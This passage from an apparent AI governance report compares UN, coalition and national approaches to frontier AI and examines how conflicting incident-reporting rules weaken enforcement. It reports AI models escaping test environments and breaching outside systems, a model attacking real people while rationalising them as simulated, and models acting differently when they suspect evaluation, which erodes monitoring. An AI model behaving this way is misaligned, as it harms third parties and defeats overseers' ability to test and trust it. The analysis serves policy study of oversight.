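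Laws based on voluntary practice can also have the same limits. California required developers to publish frameworks, which they were already used to doing, but did not require independent audits. A law based on the first OECD reports could likewise require companies to have a process for testing models but not to disclose the results. Bogen and colleagues recommend that future reports include more quantitative measurements and identify which parts an independent auditor has checked. For alignment, useful figures would include how often a model deceived its testers and how often monitors detected the deception.

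## How states choose between the UN, smaller coalitions and bodies of their own

Governments decide which international bodies exist and who may join them, so they largely determine the choices developers have later. In the week of 21 September 2026, when world leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly, companies and governments put forward several competing plans for frontier AI.

On the Monday, OpenAI asked the United States to lead an effort to write global technical standards, and the leaders of Finland and Norway jointly called for stronger international oversight. On the Tuesday, President Trump told the Assembly that the US "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). On the Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council.

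### OpenAI's plan for American-led standards

Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) notes that several industry leaders had just called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next generation of models. OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening yet and that "we should not pursue it" until it is safe. It worried that people could lose oversight of research they no longer understand. It called the attack on Hugging Face a preview of such risks, though self-improvement did not directly cause it.

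Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects that the standards could cover:

- progress towards self-improvement, including how much research inside an AI company runs autonomously;
- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review;
- incidents, with common rules for classifying, tracking and reporting them and common levels of severity.

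The first two would give officials a common measure of how much research AI is doing, which neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice provides. Rules on human review would matter most for alignment, because a model that helps train its successor could pass on its faults or hide them before anyone checked.

OpenAI wants CAISI (the US testing institute) and national industry bodies to run the standard-setting. They would build on the institutes in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to write them into law.

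OpenAI compared this to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their national authority. The comparison only partly supports its case. China belongs to both the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency through which governments agree aviation standards, and the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks, so OpenAI's examples have wider membership than the group of institutes it named. Aviation also depends on the kind of prior approval that OpenAI ruled out, since national authorities certify aircraft and license pilots before anyone flies.

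None of the ten institutes is Chinese. In May, OpenAI had supported a US-led global AI body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The two ideas are compatible if China joins later, but by then the other countries would have written the first standards.

The EU's AI Office is not on the list either, although France and Germany are. The reason may be innocent, since the AI Office is a regulator and the institutes mostly do testing and research. But it is also the body that can fine OpenAI. If the institutes agreed on a narrower definition of a serious incident than the one in the EU's Code, OpenAI could cite that definition in a dispute with the AI Office.

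In its June blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI had argued for American leadership because the US government has classified intelligence, expertise in cyber, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing facilities that no private company can replicate. These are good reasons to let Americans lead on tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they are less convincing for self-improvement, where most of the evidence is inside the companies.

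OpenAI's proposals have since gone beyond measurement. In September the company promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A standard that set such a limit would be hard to reconcile with the September promise of no approval requirements, because somebody would have to refuse permission for a model that exceeded the limit.

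OpenAI's proposal mostly fills a gap, since there were hardly any rules on self-improvement. Its timing could suggest an attempt to avoid stricter rules, because the EU had begun enforcing its duties on general-purpose models seven weeks earlier. But OpenAI did not ask any government to accept the new standards in place of its laws, though it had asked California to do so in 2025. The proposal would become regime shifting if OpenAI later used the institutes' standards to argue for changes to the European rules.

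### The joint call for control of frontier AI

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The official count at launch was 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Stanciuc counted 21 countries when the Dutch government published the text the next day (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

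The United States and China did not join, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) doubts the prospects for global rules without them. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were also missing from the launch list, and none of the most capable models comes from a country on it.

The leaders made separate requests of companies, governments and the UN's members. They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since they addressed this request to companies, not legislators. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries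 in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

The most ambitious request is for UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This would not commit them to founding one. Verification would be new, because neither the OECD nor ISO checks whether a developer's account of its models is true.

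The leaders do not mention self-improving systems, but a threshold could cover them. For example, the institution could convene states once AI was doing most of a developer's research. It would need a way to measure this, which OpenAI proposed on the same day, so the two plans could complement each other.

### The Security Council briefing

France held the Council's presidency in September and convened the meeting. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) lists four invited speakers: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. The list omits the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, although *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had cited a Reuters report that they would probably brief the Council too. *AI leaders warn UN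 of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Reuters, 2026) also refers to executives from three companies.

Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements that promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states evaluate frontier models. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about new threats.

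Altman also told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Taken literally, this is a stricter alignment requirement than anything in California's law. Someone other than the developer would have to judge the evidence to enforce this, and OpenAI's plan from the Monday gave nobody that power. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called on developers to "pace the frontier".

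| | OpenAI's proposal | The joint call | Altman at the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Shared measures of capability, without mandatory review before release | Mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators | Common standards for capabilities and risks |
| Incident reporting | Common severity levels and rules for reporting | Shared reports of serious safety incidents | Fast, accurate reports and secure channels |
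| Self-improving systems | Measures of automated research, triggers for human review | No specific request | No systems without strong evidence of safety |
| Who would run it | CAISI, other national institutes and industry bodies | Governments, and possibly a new international institution | No single body; governments should shape the main decisions |

The three columns are most similar on incident reporting. A shared reporting system would help even if governments agreed on nothing else, because a failure in one company's model may well appear in another's. The columns differ most on evaluation, where only the joint call would make testing compulsory.

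The governments on the Council disagreed about who should write the rules. France's foreign minister urged states to write them together within the UN and to strengthen monitoring. Britain's foreign secretary stressed that governments are responsible for safety and that companies should be transparent. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls, while China called for shared global governance.

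Russia's position had something in common with the American one. Its representative wanted people to stay in control of AI but said each state should set its own controls. He thought international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, which would give every participating government a veto and keep companies out of the decisions.

These differences matter because the Council is the UN body that can issue binding orders to states. Three countries from the joint call, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, held temporary seats in 2026 and could propose a resolution, but the US, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it. The companies' appearance before the Council was not forum shopping in any useful sense, because they had accepted an invitation and the Council was not considering a rule that could have applied to them.

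### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments and others. Both deal only with non-military AI.

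Neither body can give developers orders, and neither writes technical standards. The panel could still affect standards indirectly. If it found current tests for deception unreliable, a regulator could cite that finding against a company that relied on them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has had this kind of influence on climate policy, though governments approve its summaries line by line.

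Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should use these bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and the necessary safeguards. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he wanted governments to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which in his view earned public trust because governments held their makers to account.

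Guterres and OpenAI both chose aviation as an example to follow. OpenAI cited it to show that countries can share standards without giving up authority, whereas Guterres cited it because its manufacturers are held accountable. A common evaluation method would suit both, but they would disagree about what should happen to a company whose model failed the evaluation.

### Why the United States prefers bodies it leads

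In his speech, Trump repeated a position his administration had taken a year earlier. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told the Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In the General Assembly's February 2026 vote on the scientific panel's members, only the US and Paraguay were opposed. According to 尚 and 谭, Kratsios told the September 2026 meeting that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause.

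The administration still takes part in some international work. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that efforts at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere had often promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them. But the plan told officials to use America's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote its own approach. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that works on AI supply chains. Earlier, under President Biden, the US was the first chair of the network of safety institutes.

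Voting rules probably explain much of these choices. The US has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, where its opposition did not stop the UN scientific panel. In a small network of testing institutes, the other members have good reason to accommodate the US because it has the leading developers, the most computing power and much of the classified expertise. China is also absent from the network.

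This is forum shopping in a broad sense, because the administration chooses the venues most likely to give it what it wants. Its refusal is better understood as an attempt to prevent a future UN rule than as an escape from an existing one, since no UN body had written a rule for frontier developers. The administration's stated objection was to centralised control, so it would have had similar reasons to refuse even if the UN had been excellent at technical work.

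OpenAI's proposal suits this policy well because it gives Washington the lead and includes a promise not to create licences. OpenAI may have written it partly with the administration in mind, although it could also have thought that a plan without American support would fail. Trump rejected a global attempt to regulate AI, but his rejection does not necessarily rule out voluntary technical standards.

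### China's support for the UN and an organisation of its own

China has consistently presented the UN as the main venue for AI governance. In 2024 it sponsored a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. At the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving equal weight to development and security.

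China has an advantage at the UN, where many developing countries buy Chinese technology and share its objections to American dominance. It also has fewer alternatives, since it does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the network of safety institutes. Its support for the UN is therefore weak evidence of forum shopping, because a government that wanted strict global rules and was excluded from the smaller bodies would also support the UN.

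Chinese companies at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are a better example. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards there for facial recognition and video surveillance. Companies can propose standards at the ITU, but governments have the final say. European and North American companies do much of their standards work elsewhere, such as in the Internet Engineering Task Force, so they had less of a presence at the ITU to oppose the proposals.

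Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own. A company whose products already match the standard then has an advantage when those governments buy equipment. The decision by ZTE, China Telecom and Dahua to use the ITU looks like forum shopping for commercial gain, because they faced little opposition there and its members were likely customers. Telecommunications companies had also worked at the ITU for decades, but this innocent reason explains the choice better for ZTE and China Telecom than for Dahua, which makes surveillance cameras.

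The episode still affects American policy. The 2025 Action Plan criticized Chinese influence and cited standards for facial recognition and surveillance as its example. The same tactic would be harder with frontier AI, because only a few companies know how to test the most capable models and regulators would notice if most of those companies were absent. But a standard on monitoring AI agents, for example, could spread through the ITU to dozens of countries before developers elsewhere paid much attention to it.

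Three days after the US published the Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. China suggested the city for the organization's headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China presented it as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries and to coordinate rules, and said it would support the UN's work.

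Whether such an organisation becomes a rival in Morse and Keohane's sense depends on what it does. Training officials and sharing open models would not conflict with any existing body's rules. Certifying Chinese models under its own tests would come much closer, because a government that imported the models could accept the certificate and ignore stricter tests from elsewhere. The proposal already gives China some bargaining power, since excluding China from other bodies becomes riskier if it can offer developing countries an alternative.

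China has its own AI Safety Governance Framework, which it can take to any of these venues. On 14 September 2026 its authorities released version 3.0, which, according to Zhang, updated the classification of safety risks and the recommended countermeasures. This was the third version in about two years, so China revises its framework much faster than ISO usually revises a standard.

### What middle powers can do without the two leaders

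Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate directly, but their companies, hospitals and governments use the models. Their leaders therefore need information and outside testing more than freedom for a domestic industry. The joint call for shared incident reports and access to trusted evaluation in every region fits these needs.

The middle powers have some leverage even without the US and China. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the EU can restrict AI models in a market of about 450 million people. Using this leverage would have drawbacks, however. Withholding machines, for example, would also hurt ASML, and the US has leverage over the company because its machines contain American technology.

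Their coalition has continued to work outside the UN. Six governments signed the Paris Call in November: France and five from the September launch list (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway). Companies also signed it, unlike the September call. The declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists the September call and the Security Council meeting among the efforts it builds on. Its signatories also promise a public repository that could include testing tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.

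Britain was not on the launch list in September, but on 12 November it agreed with Norway to deepen cooperation on AI security and international governance, among other subjects (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The agreement lets Britain work with Norway without endorsing a new UN institution that Washington might oppose. But that may not be the reason for it, since Britain already has one of the strongest testing institutes and Norway would gain from working with it.

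Australia turned to national law. In 2024 its government had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. In November 2026, two months after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese joined the call, Australia announced plans for mandatory duties. These duties would complement the international effort, because a legal duty can refer to an international standard that is otherwise voluntary. Australia has limited leverage, since a developer that disliked the duties could delay releasing its models there or withhold them. An Australian law would therefore be easier to enforce if it matched those of larger markets.

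The middle powers were mostly trying to fill a gap. No international institution was verifying frontier developers' claims about their models, and the leaders asked for a stricter system than the one they had. If they founded an institution without the US and China, it would resemble the landmine treaty, which neither has joined. That treaty still helped people in the countries that joined. An AI agreement would protect its members less, because a model that escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory could attack computers anywhere.

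### The network of safety institutes

The institutes that OpenAI wants to build on already have a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US. Members have run joint tests in which several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their methods. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, they focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking models by safety. This work is slow, but a common standard depends on different testers getting similar results.

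In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes a narrower purpose. The US had renamed its own institute six months earlier, so American preferences probably influenced the change. If so, it fits the pattern Morse and Keohane describe, in which an institution adapts to keep a powerful member that might otherwise leave.

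The change need not harm alignment. A network focused on measurement can still measure how often a model deceives its testers, and a technical body may keep American support more easily than a political one. But the network has less reason to say what level of deception is acceptable, so governments or developers would have to decide that themselves.

Fort, in the 2024 study of the institutes' role in standards, sets out three groups in which they could work:

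1. The signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI safety that ten countries and the EU agreed in May 2024. China is not one of them.
2. The US and China, possibly with other Seoul signatories.
3. A globally inclusive group, with work through bodies such as ISO.

Fort treats these as parallel tracks, with the institutes keeping the results consistent. OpenAI's September proposal is closest to the first track, though it adds India and Kenya. The joint call is closer to the third because it is addressed to all UN members.

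Developing standards without China would be faster, and safer when the tests are sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks also shows which attacks to try, so governments have reason to share it only with allies. But standards written without China would not bind Chinese developers, some of which release models that anyone can download. American companies could then argue, as OpenAI did to California in 2025, that strict rules handicap them against China.

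Work with China could begin with subjects where neither side would give up an advantage, such as a common definition of a loss-of-control incident or a method for detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. A modest precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI safety institutes could also work with the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presented in February 2025 as its counterpart to them.

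A deal between governments would not be enough for a standard on self-improvement, because each side would want evidence that the other's companies were following it. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot see how much of its research a company has automated. Inspectors would need access to staff, records and computing logs, and neither government has let the other's officials examine its leading developers. The institutes could at least develop the measurements first and test them on companies in their own countries.

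## What conflicting standards do to the enforcement of alignment requirements

A model's escape from a test environment is one of the easier alignment failures to regulate, because the owners of the systems it enters can notice the intrusion. Regulators may therefore learn of the escape without having inspectors inside the laboratory. Developers test AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) in closed environments meant to keep them out of other people's computers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from such an environment and entered outside systems without authorisation. In August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose a breach of another company's systems during safety testing, after Anthropic and OpenAI,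 according to Nolan (2026).

### Who has to report an escape

Suppose an agent gets out of a test, enters another company's computers and copies data, but injures nobody. The table shows what four of the texts would require of the developer.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | White House accord | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the event count? | Yes, if the breach is serious | Usually not, unless the model also deceived its developer | Yes, as a failure of the company's controls | Only if the company's own procedures cover it |
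| Who receives the report? | The AI Office | Cal OES, if the event counts | A committee of the company's board; the federal task force has also asked for reports | Whoever the company's procedures name |
| Deadline | Five days after the developer learns that its model was involved | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | The company decides |
| Penalty for not reporting | None in the Code; up to 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | None | At worst, loss of the certificate |

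The Code's five-day deadline applies only to "serious" incidents, a term that leaves some room for argument. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the AI Act itself. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the test, which could remove both duties.

SB 53 has a much higher threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for such a risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is deception of the developer. A stolen customer database would rarely qualify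 under any of these.

Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if somebody is hurt, a condition that is easy to miss. The law firm Fisher Phillips leaves it out of its summary of the law, which gives "loss of control" as an example of a reportable incident. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now calls it a mistake that the law did not cover OpenAI's incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

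California's gap is unrelated to the EU's research exemption. SB 53 clearly provides for reports about models that a company uses only internally, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for incident reports to include whether the incident was associated with internal use.

The White House accord describes the event more directly than the other texts do, and its controls apply during training as well as deployment. But the internal team and the outside auditor both report to the board committee, so a company could follow the accord's text exactly and tell no outsider except its auditor. The task force's request for reports goes further, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

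The administration also has a separate, unpublished framework for giving officials early access to models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that occur before a model's release. One source described its definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Officials showed companies the final document at a meeting in August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the people who have to apply it rely partly on memory.

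A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would handle the escape under its own procedures. An auditor might examine the records at the next regular visit, probably long after the EU deadline had passed.

Reports to California are confidential. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor can see them, but passages that the company considers trade secrets may be removed.

These four rules conflict in a loose sense, since an event can be serious enough to report under one but not under another. None of them forbids what another requires, so a developer could satisfy all four by sending the EU report and keeping good records. There is also no sign of strategic inconsistency, in which somebody deliberately writes a conflicting rule to weaken an existing one. But the different reporting thresholds still give a developer several arguments against a penalty.

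### How a developer can use the differences

A developer accused of breaking one rule can cite another accepted standard as proof of reasonable care. This defence would be more useful against words such as "serious", "adequate" and "state of the art" than against a fixed deadline, which leaves little room for interpretation. For example, a developer that had not reported a data theft to the AI Office could point out that California considered the same question and chose to require reports only when somebody is hurt.

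An EU court would probably give this argument little weight in deciding what "serious" means in EU law. But the argument might help the developer present its silence as an honest mistake and get a smaller fine. It should carry more weight in a negligence case, where common practice counts as evidence, and an ISO certificate would also help there.

Developers can also dispute the test method. Suppose the AI Office wants to show that a developer should have foreseen an escape. Its evaluators run the model 100 times and it escapes five times, but the developer's own tests, which used different tools and instructions, recorded no escapes. Both results could be correct. If each method was approved by a recognised body, the AI Office has to prove that its method was better before it can prove that the developer was at fault.

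A third option is auditor shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve of what it already does. Under the White House accord, a company could ask several firms how they would assess an escape and hire the one with the most lenient method. If several standards are available, an auditor can honestly certify the company against one that it meets.

Auditors can be lenient even when there is only one standard. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some plants at random, pay the auditors from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants they visited polluted less. Factory smoke is much easier to measure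 than deception by an AI model, so auditors who depend on AI developers for work would have even more room to be lenient.

American law does little to stop this. CSIS notes that SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, and LawAI points out that the law does not protect evaluators from retaliation if they report a problem or take part in a government investigation. An evaluator that finds something alarming may therefore lose the client and have no remedy under SB 53. Illinois requires outside evaluation, which at least stops a company from avoiding auditors altogether.

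A developer can also wait for harmonisation, as companies covered by the EU's high-risk rules could when the technical standards came late. Axios lists questions about incidents that Congress has not settled, including what counts as one, how long an investigation should take and who should conduct it. The companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. A developer could truthfully argue that a common definition is on the way, and that a regulator should not punish it under one that will soon be out of date.

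Waiting for an agreed definition is sometimes the right policy, because companies waste money if they build a reporting system and then have to replace it. But leading developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that waited a year would miss several of them.

### The effect on the expected penalty

Hypothetical probabilities can illustrate how much these arguments could be worth. The expected penalty is the chance that the regulator detects a breach, times the chance that its finding survives a legal challenge, times the fine.

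A firm with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum EU fine of 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion. Suppose it conceals an escape that it should have reported. If the AI Office has a 50% chance of finding out and then an 80% chance of proving its case, the expected penalty is at most 0.5 × 0.8 × €1.5 billion = €600 million, since the Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance that the finding survives | Highest expected penalty |
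|---|---|---|---|
| One clear standard | 50% | 80% | €600 million |
| A rival standard supports the firm | 50% | 40% | €300 million |
| A rival standard and a lenient auditor | 25% | 40% | €150 million |

In this example, a rival standard halves the expected penalty from €600 million to €300 million, even though EU law stays the same. To restore the original figure, the AI Office would have to detect every breach (1 × 0.4 × €1.5 billion = €600 million), which its small evaluation unit is unlikely to manage.

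Reporting also draws attention to whatever allowed the agent to escape, which could itself breach the duty to reduce systemic risks. Assume the Commission can fine the firm separately for each breach, up to the same ceiling, and that the original odds apply to both. If the firm stays silent, it expects to pay at most €600 million for the concealment and €600 million for the failure behind it, or €1.2 billion in total. If it reports, it avoids the first fine, but detection of the failure becomes certain, so it expects to pay up to 1 × 0.8 × €1.5 billion, which is also €1.2 billion.

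On these numbers, reporting and silence cost the firm the same. If a rival definition of "serious" halves the chance that the concealment finding survives, silence costs €300 million + €600 million = €900 million, which is €300 million less than reporting. The Commission could respond by reducing fines for firms that report promptly. A reduction of a quarter would lower the cost of reporting to €900 million, and a larger one would make reporting cheaper than silence.

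Actual fines may be far below the ceiling. At a tenth of the maximum, the rival standard would save the firm only €30 million in the table's first comparison, and the firm would probably care more about its reputation than the fine. The amounts are smaller still in California, where a firm of this size would hardly notice $1 million. The uncertainty about SB 53's definition matters mainly because the definition determines whether the state learns of the incident.

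### Why alignment duties are easier to dispute than security duties

Regulators who enforce ordinary computer security rules have fairly good evidence to work with. Companies have used common standards for years, and a missing software update or a badly stored password is a fault under nearly all of them. Inspectors can miss faults, but a firewall works the same way during an inspection as at any other time.

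On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. In these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested can behave well until the test ends, so a clean result is weaker evidence of alignment than it appears.

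A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure the difference. An investigator reviewed transcripts of automated audits using interpretability tools, which show some of what goes on inside a model, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

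The 43% is more worrying for a regulator than the 96%, because it concerns the model's choices and not just its suspicions. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, test awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for test awareness. For example, if a regulator knew that a model was deceptive twice as often when it did not suspect a test, the regulator could double the measured rate.

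Test awareness can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of the British institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

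This gives a developer two possible defences. If its model does well in a test, the developer can cite the result, and the regulator can't easily show that the model behaved well only because it had noticed the test. If the model does badly, the developer can reply that the model believed nobody real was involved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A regulator that wrote this into its rules would largely remove the second defence but not the first.

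The British institute and Anthropic have already disagreed in this way. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. If two expert teams studying the same behaviour can't settle this, a court would struggle to decide whether a developer had fixed the problem.

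Car regulators faced a similar difficulty with Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use. Proving that an AI developer is at fault could be harder, though, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose.

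Monitoring models in real use is also becoming less reliable. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the institute's findings, concludes that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. Reading a model's reasoning is of limited use if the reasoning is misleading, as Mythos 5's justifications were.

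Some alignment duties are more vulnerable to conflicting standards than others. A duty to show that a model rarely deceives people depends almost entirely on tests and monitors. A duty to report an escape depends on whether the agent reached somebody else's computers, which the victim's records can often prove regardless of what the agent believed at the time. Disputes about the reporting duty are therefore mostly about legal definitions, which legislators can fix more easily than researchers can fix the tests.

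### How overlapping rules can help enforcement

If one regulator fails, another may still act. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, but the AI Office could ask questions about it under European law. A single worldwide rule with California's definition of an incident would have left no regulator with a duty to look into it.

Private lawsuits are another backup. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the same incident, brought by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow. They allege a violation of the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, a California law separate from SB 53. They also rely on SB 53 to argue that the model's autonomy is not a sufficient defence. If the court agrees, SB 53 could help make a developer pay for an incident it might not have had to report.

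Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share sale, and mentioned a lack of clarity about which laws might apply. This uncertainty helps a developer that wants to dispute a fine, but it can also make developers cautious, since they don't know which court will hear the next case or how much they might have to pay.

The invented odds from before can illustrate how much a second regulator might add. One regulator with a 50% chance of detection and an 80% chance of making its case penalises a concealed escape 40% of the time. If two regulators have the same odds and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. But if having two standards halves each regulator's chance of making its case, each succeeds only 20% of the time, and the combined chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, slightly worse than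 the 40% for one regulator with an undisputed rule.

A second regulator is much more useful if it brings its own evidence and powers than if it mainly brings another definition of alignment. In practice, regulators aren't fully independent, because they read the same company reports and each may wait for the other to act first.

The strictest large market can also set the norm for everyone. A developer that has to report an incident to the AI Office within five days has already done most of the work of reporting the same facts to anyone else. A company that sells in both Europe and the United States might adopt the broader European definition internally, so that its staff don't have to decide during an emergency which law an escape falls under. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than the EU's, so it could become the working deadline for incidents that meet New York's definition.

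The strictest market's rules affect a company's practices elsewhere more for reporting than for testing. A developer can delay a model in Europe, or sell a more restricted version there, and skip the European tests elsewhere, but a model's escape is the same incident in Europe and California. Strict reporting rules can therefore help a company learn about its own failures everywhere, without informing other governments. A good internal procedure does not oblige the company to send its report to California, and the EU's AI Office may keep the reports it receives confidential.

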